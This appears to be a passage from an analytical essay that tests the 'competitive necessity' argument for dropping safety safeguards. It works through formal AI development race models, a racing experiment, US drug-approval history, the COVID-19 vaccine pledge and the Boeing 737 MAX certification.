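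The claim is much stronger against a reckless rival. If the chance of disaster were 30 percent with the rival in the lead, the total risk would be 21.6 percent with the safeguard and 17.5 percent without it (with *h*₀ at 0.05). That 30 percent would then have to rise by more than eight percentage points to cancel the benefit of dropping the safeguard. At the other extreme, if the rival is no more dangerous than the claimant would be without its safeguard, the left side is zero or less and dropping the safeguard can't reduce the total risk.

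The claim is weakest for a front-runner. If the claimant in the first example had an 80 percent chance of leading with the safeguard in place, the total risk would be 3.6 percent. Even if dropping the safeguard made its lead certain, the risk would rise to 5 percent.

This illustration leaves out a good deal. It assumes that only the leader can cause a disaster, although a developer that has fallen behind may be dangerous too. According to Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety relative to the winner. The inequality also includes only one rival and one kind of disaster. It has no dates, so it misses the harm done if everyone arrives sooner, with less safety research behind them. It doesn't explicitly credit the claimant for using a lead well, for example by doing safety research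 that makes the rival safer. It also treats the probabilities as known, but the entire benefit in the first example is a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate the probabilities that precisely.

### Where the race models began

The inequality takes the rival's danger as given, whereas race models are attempts to derive it from incentives. The formal literature on AI races largely starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

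A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* measures enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from overtaking is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake.

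With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.25, the leader can maintain 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The risk is higher in the first case because each team wants more badly to stop the other from winning, not because either is more reckless by nature. So a claimant who insists that a rival must never get there first may be expressing the enmity that raises the risk.

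Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu found that public information is less risky than private information except when the race is highly decisive. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut back sharply on safety to win.

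### Two firms that share a disaster

In the 2016 model, each team makes its choice once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between those two. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the danger doesn't shrink as its lead over safety grows. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

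What happens depends on how large the hazard from racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

These cutoffs reflect what a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up growth in its own capability but is spared the same growth in its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)α, and does so willingly only if the hazard is higher than that.

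Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. If a firm slightly in the lead faces a rival that always races, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing. It earns 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less, by holding back until the rival catches up and then racing. If the rival would instead slow down once the two were level, holding back would lead to permanently safe progress. At this level of danger the firms are in something like an assurance game.

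Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain here too. If a firm's new models stay hidden for a time *L* before release, it can race undetected and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazards, pacing can continue if this lag is short but may break down if it is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the lag.

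In this model, an extremely high risk of disaster rules out the racing equilibrium, so a claimant who describes such a risk has a weaker excuse for racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more pessimistic. Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and above a critical market size they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value.

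A simple example shows how that can be rational. Suppose that winning without a disaster is worth 10 to a company, a disaster is worth −100, and whoever builds the technology runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. Building the technology is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the company. If a rival builds it, the company still bears the risk but gets no prize, which is worth −20. The company would rather nobody built the technology, but if somebody will, it would rather be the winner. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research. This is only a private reason to race, because the risk in the example is 20 percent whoever wins, so the company doesn't make the public safer by taking part.

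The two models probably differ because restraint can achieve more in one than in the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that slows down directly reduces the danger, and its rival can see this and respond. A company that stays out of a race others will finish has much less effect. But UChicago Harris reports that even in the more pessimistic model, if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In the first numerical example above, keeping the claimant's safeguard would be the safer choice if the rival's danger fell by just 0.15 percentage points in response.

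### More rivals, more danger?

Claimants often point to how many rivals they have. Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed and raises the risk. But a year earlier, one of those colleagues found almost the reverse in *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

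The result seems to depend heavily on what else changes when a company enters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each new lab brings its own computing power. If the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same, two labs use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, three use 50 percent, and four use the maximum of 95 percent. If each lab instead adds its own danger to the total, individual labs may ease off as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. The presence of many competitors is therefore decent evidence of danger, but it does little to show that any one company has to cut its safeguards further.

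### How much of the race comes from competition

Gan's paper also tries to measure how much faster labs go when they compete than they would under a common rule, and why. It models three identical labs during a "takeoff period," which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

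Gan sets up the model so that racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A shared rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6 percent.

Competition for the prize and what Gan calls the hazard externality keep the racing labs from choosing that pace on their own. The externality arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while the other two labs bear the rest. Gan measures both effects by how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points, of which 7.5 are due to the competition and 0.5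 to the externality.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the risk under the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent.

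| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

To produce these figures, Gan assumes how fast the labs race and infers from that pace how strongly the prize rewards speed, rather than observing it. This attributes to the contest any part of the pace that the other forces can't explain. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed pace. Each lab also keeps the same research share throughout and can't respond to the others along the way.

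For the replacement claim, the most useful part is what happens when one lab holds back and the other two adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Restraint by one lab is a poor substitute for a common rule, but it lowers the risk by up to 18 percentage points, and the rivals slow down too. That response isn't guaranteed. If all *n* labs start at equal speeds and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *n*(*n* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three labs and more than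 fifteen times with five.

Because competition for the prize drives much of the race, shrinking the prize can reduce the risk without any limit on speed. When Gan reduces the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, the racing risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a related remedy, in which developers commit to giving away much of any extremely large profits. In that model, firms make this commitment more often when the competition is more dangerous. A claimant who says there is no alternative to matching its rivals should explain why such measures would not work.

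### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can also use up some of its lead. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks whether a single lab can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below roughly 1 percent and to reach every milestone no more than a year late. The one-year limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

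Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes about 17 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. With a lead of six months, safety research would have to be at least 72 percent as productive. Nobody has measured this productivity, so it is hard for a claimant to say with confidence whether its lead is long enough.

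Gan's main strategy is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development schedule after a delay. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and much of the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. However, the model fixes the rival's catch-up time, so it doesn't show whether the rival would speed up on seeing the leader pause.

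### What people did in a laboratory race

The models assume that rivals calculate their responses to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually respond. They recruited participants online and paired them to play competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The winner got 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything in a "setback." The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

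The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

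The other findings come from exploratory analyses. The clearest is that people tended to follow their opponent. After an opponent's unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But the size of this effect depends on the statistical model. Among participants who had just played safe themselves, the odds were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the main model. They were about 1.3 times as high in the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, and there the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

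The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the full model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, however, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.

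The design also limits what the experiment can show about public risk. The setback hurt only the winner, so participants risked their own money, not anyone else's safety. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. A single round was a deadlock, since both players earned more if both chose unsafe development than if both chose safe development. Counting the prize and the risk of a setback, two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each. Two who never did could expect 61 each in the 10 percent group, but only 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. So the low-risk group had no real dilemma, while players in the other two groups often raced each other even though racing lowered their expected earnings.

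### What a claimant can assert

A claimant can fairly cite this research to say that competition pushes developers to go faster than they would jointly choose and that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which are both reasons to ask for such a rule.

The research gives much less support to the replacement claim. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms are equally dangerous at the same capability, and Gan's three labs are identical. Neither model contains a careful developer that a reckless one would replace if it withdrew, so neither can show that restraint backfires in this way. The gap between *h*ᵣ and *h*₀ has to be estimated from evidence about the actual companies, such as their test results and accident records. Polborn's model does allow players to value winning differently, and in it the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.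 This would help a claimant explain why it feels pressure to keep up, but it doesn't show that the world is safer when the others do so.

A claimant also has to say how it expects rivals to respond. It can't easily assume that they will do nothing, because it argues that companies have to respond when a competitor drops a safeguard. If that is true of the claimant, it is presumably true of its rivals, and *d* is greater than zero.

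## Pharmaceuticals: the drug lag and the vaccine pledge

For more than fifty years, critics have argued that the United States tests new drugs so strictly that it falls behind other countries, citing Britain in the 1970s and China now. During the COVID-19 vaccine race, Russia approved a vaccine before any large trial, but its Western competitors still finished their trials.

### What the 1962 amendments required

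From 1938, an American company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within sixty days, the company could go ahead. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. (The FDA had never approved it.)

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas describe the main changes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies now had to supply scientific evidence that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, they had to send the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials. The FDA also gained control over advertising claims, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency failed to respond within sixty days.

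The number of new drugs then fell sharply. From 1957 to 1961, 233 new chemical entities (compounds not previously marketed) reached the US market, followed by 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. By one estimate, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972.

### Was there a lag, and did the law cause it?

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, Britain got about twice as many first as the United States did. According to *The drug lag* (1989), Britain was still ahead between 1977 and 1987, when it was first with 114 drugs and the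 United States with 41, and the average lag was no shorter at the end of that period than at the beginning.

There was a lag, but its cause is harder to establish. The economist Sam Peltzman fitted a model of the demand for new drugs to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the entire shortfall to them. Grabowski and colleagues point out that the shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962.

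The decline in new drugs had several possible explanations besides regulation. The FDA first said that only the number of unimportant drugs had fallen, but most academic rankings of new drugs contradict this. It later argued that the easy discoveries were running out, and noted that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so much that there would have been fewer new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing. Better toxicology also made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted much of it without a legal requirement.

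Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using Britain as a control. Scarcer discoveries, fear of another thalidomide and better toxicology should have affected both the United States and Britain, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, in constant 1963 dollars.

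| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, American productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 and British productivity by a factor of 2.8. If Britain's decline reflects every cause except the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of about 2.1. More careful versions of the calculation imply that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total increase. Once Britain began to require proof of efficacy, its productivity fell faster than America's.

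The comparison uses only two years of British data from before 1962. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the amendments probably raised their costs too, which would make the estimate too low. Still, the comparison is much more credible than Peltzman's, and it suggests that the law was a major cause of the decline but not the only one.

People also disagreed about how much the lag hurt patients. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, conceded that it existed but said the country had missed no significant breakthrough, as Time's *Medicine* reported. Yet the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while several appeared in Britain, according to Cato Institute's *Rx*. Econlib cites an estimate by Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they took less safe drugs instead of the sedative nitrazepam, which reached them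 five years after Britain. But Britain also sold more new drugs and, as one would expect, had more cases of poisoning from them.

The critics argued mainly that the safeguard caused more deaths than it prevented, which is not really an argument from competitive necessity. They used Britain as evidence of what American patients were missing, and didn't say that the United States had to relax its rules because Britain's were laxer. One test is whether they would have dropped the complaint if Britain had adopted the same rule. Britain largely did so in 1971, and the complaint continued. The dispute also had a competitive side, since American companies began to launch more of their drugs abroad first and moved some research there.

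### User fees and deadlines

Congress responded in 1992 with a law that sped up reviews and left the requirement for proof in place. Drug companies would pay fees, which the FDA would use to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA would decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others. After 1997, the twelve-month deadline dropped to ten. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing the fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

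The deadlines may have made the reviews worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent later received such a warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

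Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month. There was no such peak before 1992.

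They then compared 337 drugs, controlling for the disease treated, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. A possible explanation is that reviewers ran short of time for the last steps, such as writing the label and consulting outside experts. FDA staff had complained of this in a 2003 survey.

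Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, also disputed the new one. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, argues that the new study contains clear errors and omits obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Difficult drugs are a particular concern, because they may take longest to review and also be the most likely to cause trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that no such study can eliminate it.

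Evidence from other countries makes it more plausible that rushed approvals do harm, but it also suggests that the 1992 law is not the only cause of the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the share of any other month. Drugs approved in such rushes had more serious side effects. No formal deadline explains the pattern. Cohen and colleagues suspect that regulators want to finish outstanding work and know that the public compares them by how many drugs they approve. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many lives the same drugs saved. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year or reviewing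 some of the rushed ones again.

### Why the vaccine trials went ahead

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, when its developers had tested it on just 76 volunteers and had not published any results. Trials of that size (phases 1 and 2) can reveal common side effects and show whether the body produces antibodies. Only a phase 3 trial, in which thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, can show whether it prevents disease.

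On September 8, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi pledged to seek approval or emergency authorization only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They were probably more worried about American politics than about Russia. President Trump had said in August that a vaccine might be ready by the November election, and many Americans feared that the FDA would give in to political pressure. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September.

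A Western company would have gained very little by copying Russia, because it could not have sold a vaccine to its richest customers without phase 3 results. The FDA had announced in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective, and in October it asked for a median of two months of follow-up. The American government had agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

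American law shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits during the pandemic, so fear of damages can't have been the main thing holding them back. But liability still mattered, because the shield covered only products that had the FDA's permission, and most of the nine companies had other drugs to protect. Lebergott had argued decades earlier, in discussing thalidomide, that a bad new drug endangers a company's whole product line.

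Russia also gained little time. Moscow opened its mass vaccination clinics on December 5, three days before Britain began giving people the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which had by then been through a trial of about 44,000 people. Sputnik V later had a reported effectiveness of 91.6 percent in its own large trial, but the European Medicines Agency never authorized it during the pandemic, and the World Health Organization never gave it an emergency listing. Dozens of other countries did authorize it, some because they couldn't get enough Western doses. So buyers rewarded trial evidence most reliably when they had other vaccines to choose from.

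The pledge was a weak signal because it had no penalties and mostly promised what the FDA already required. It may have helped with the rivalry among the nine companies. Each could worry that another would apply early if the FDA lowered its standards, so the rivalry perhaps resembled an assurance game.

Waiting for proof did harm, because people were dying every day. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But companies achieved most of that acceleration by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they had results, while governments bore much of the financial risk. The large trials also screened out a weak vaccine. CureVac, a German company that had not signed the pledge, reported in 2021 that its candidate was only 48 percent effective, just below the FDA's minimum.

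### Faster trials in China

The drug lag has since reversed, though companies still have to prove that their drugs work. More than half of all new drugs now reach the United States first, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the Department of Health and Human Services. High American prices are probably part of the reason. The department now wants to speed up phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, because they are moving to China.

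The evidence that China is ahead in clinical trials is fairly strong. China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed America's in 2021, and by 2024 it had 39 percent of all newly registered trials. In April 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said China was starting four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States (Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, 2026). Mikhail writes for the FDA in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that trials that may take two years in the United States take nine months in China. But trials were moving abroad before China's rise. Cooley notes that by 2010 more than half of clinical trial sites were already outside the United States.

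It is much less clear that American safeguards are to blame. The FDA has 30 days to object to a first human trial, a period HHS itself calls comparable to those in China and Australia. The long delays come before and after this review. Companies take an average of 380 days to submit an application after requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA, partly because they misunderstand the rules and run tests the FDA doesn't need. Ethics reviews and contract negotiations can then add as much as 13 months.

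Many of the proposed remedies would therefore be sensible even if China were slow. The FDA plans to explain more clearly which data it wants, let companies reuse what they know from similar products, and show them online when it has finished reviewing a change to a trial. It expects companies to save 6 to 12 months by supplying only the data a first trial requires. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) adds that the department thinks the whole plan could halve the time American trials take.

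Other proposals affect the safeguards themselves. Draft guidance from December 2025 would reduce animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of protein drug, and the FDA wants to accept tests in one animal species instead of two for some other products. In April 2026, it asked for easier entry into phase 1 as part of its 2027 budget (BioSpace, *FDA's 2027 budget proposes permanent rare disease vouchers, easier entry to clinic*). The National Institutes of Health plans to change the requirements for ethics boards (Fierce Biotech, *Federal health agencies announce plan to speed phase 1 clinical trials*). The FDA has also launched a pilot program, with applications due by October 30, 2026, in which outside institutions help companies prepare and review their requests to begin human trials. These institutions may include contract research organizations, which make their money by running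 trials.

The department says none of this will compromise safety. If that is right, it can justify the changes without citing China. But if a second animal species catches dangers that the first one misses, testing on only one will expose volunteers to those dangers, regardless of how fast China moves.

The department could argue instead that trials are safer under American supervision, so relaxing the rules slightly is worthwhile if it brings some back. It mentions that some Chinese trials trade away oversight and quality control for flexibility. But if the changes brought back one trial for every ten of the same size already in the United States, each volunteer in the returning trial would have to gain more than ten times as much protection as each volunteer in the other ten lost for volunteers to be safer overall. Nobody has published figures that would settle this.

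### The three questions and the five premises

In the table, the United States is the claimant in the disputes over the drug lag and Chinese trials, and the arguments made by the critics or the department are taken as its preferences. In the vaccine race, the claimant is a Western company deciding whether to copy Russia.

| Test | Drug lag | Vaccine race | Chinese trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop if the rival drops? | Yes, say critics | No | Yes, says HHS |
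| Prefer all keep to all drop? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Keep if the rival keeps? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| 1. Keeping it costs real ground | Yes, in part | Very little | Partly shown |
| 2. Rivals won't match it | False from 1971 | True of Russia | Varies by safeguard |
| 3. The loss harms public safety | Plausible | Not shown | Not shown |
| 4. No milder remedy | False | False | False for most delays |
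| 5. No wider than necessary | Deadlines disputed | Trials kept | Depends on the proposal |

The vaccine race is a game of harmony, so the argument from competitive necessity fails at the first question. It would be unfair to accuse the critics of the 1962 amendments of using a pretext, even though the other two columns look like deadlock, which normally indicates one. The critics said openly that the rules did more harm than good, and would have said so about any country's rules. The evidence on drug approvals is the right way to judge that claim.

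The department's case is more mixed, because it calls the requirements unnecessary and also cites the race with China as a reason for removing them. If it thinks some of them are worth keeping only if other countries keep them too, it could seek a common rule through the International Council for Harmonisation. The FDA and its Chinese counterpart both belong to the council, which already publishes shared guidelines on the animal tests that should precede human trials. Chinese companies also need the FDA's approval to sell drugs in the US, and the department expects them to account for 35 percent of FDA approvals by 2040. The FDA could therefore refuse data from any early trial, in any country, that didn't protect volunteers to its own standard.

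## Aerospace: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing faced a strong rival in Airbus when it decided in 2011 to build the 737 MAX. Competition explains the timing of that decision much better than it explains why the plane was dangerous. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

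### From the A320neo to the MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent greater fuel efficiency. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes Boeing's response. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to build a new small plane by about the end of the decade.

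That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing changed its mind. In July American ordered 260 Airbus planes, half of them neos, but also pledged to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines. By the end of August, five airlines had committed to buy 496 of the re-engined 737s. One industry analyst estimated that developing them would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

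Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots. One of its design objectives was that pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, could switch to the MAX with at most 16 hours of computer-based training and no time in a simulator. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. By January 2017, Southwest had 200 of the planes on firm order and options on another 191, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing up to $391 million on sales to Southwest alone.

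### What MCAS did

The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, this software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could do so repeatedly if the reading stayed high.

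The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one failed, the software could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, if they worked out what was wrong in time. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds but didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if parts failed.

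On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same plane, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident report listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the lack of information in the manuals, the badly calibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete log.

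In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then, and the crew did cut power to the stabilizer. But they couldn't move it by hand at the speed they were flying, and they apparently switched the power back on. Telling pilots about MCAS was therefore probably not enough to make the original design safe.

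### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

Boeing recognized early that MCAS might lead the FAA to require simulator training. At a meeting in June 2013, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." The House committee found that a Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed with this decision.

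Hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of the software from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who consented didn't know about the redesign. It is unclear whether anyone at Boeing coordinated the two steps. In August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, later talked at least one airline out of adding simulator training, and boasted of saving Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

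The training objective also kept other safeguards off the plane. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which checks the measured speed against a calculated one. Managers rejected it because it would add cost and might have led to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from newer rules on cockpit alerts. A system that met those rules would have helped pilots decide which warning to deal with first, and some experts think it might have reduced the confusion on both flights.

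### What competition required

Boeing did need a more efficient aircraft soon, because a loyal customer had just placed a huge order with Airbus and a new design would have taken years longer. Putting new engines on the 737 was a reasonable response, and it didn't make the crashes inevitable. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with the engines in the same place. MCAS now compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and pilots train in a simulator. Airlines have continued to buy the plane.

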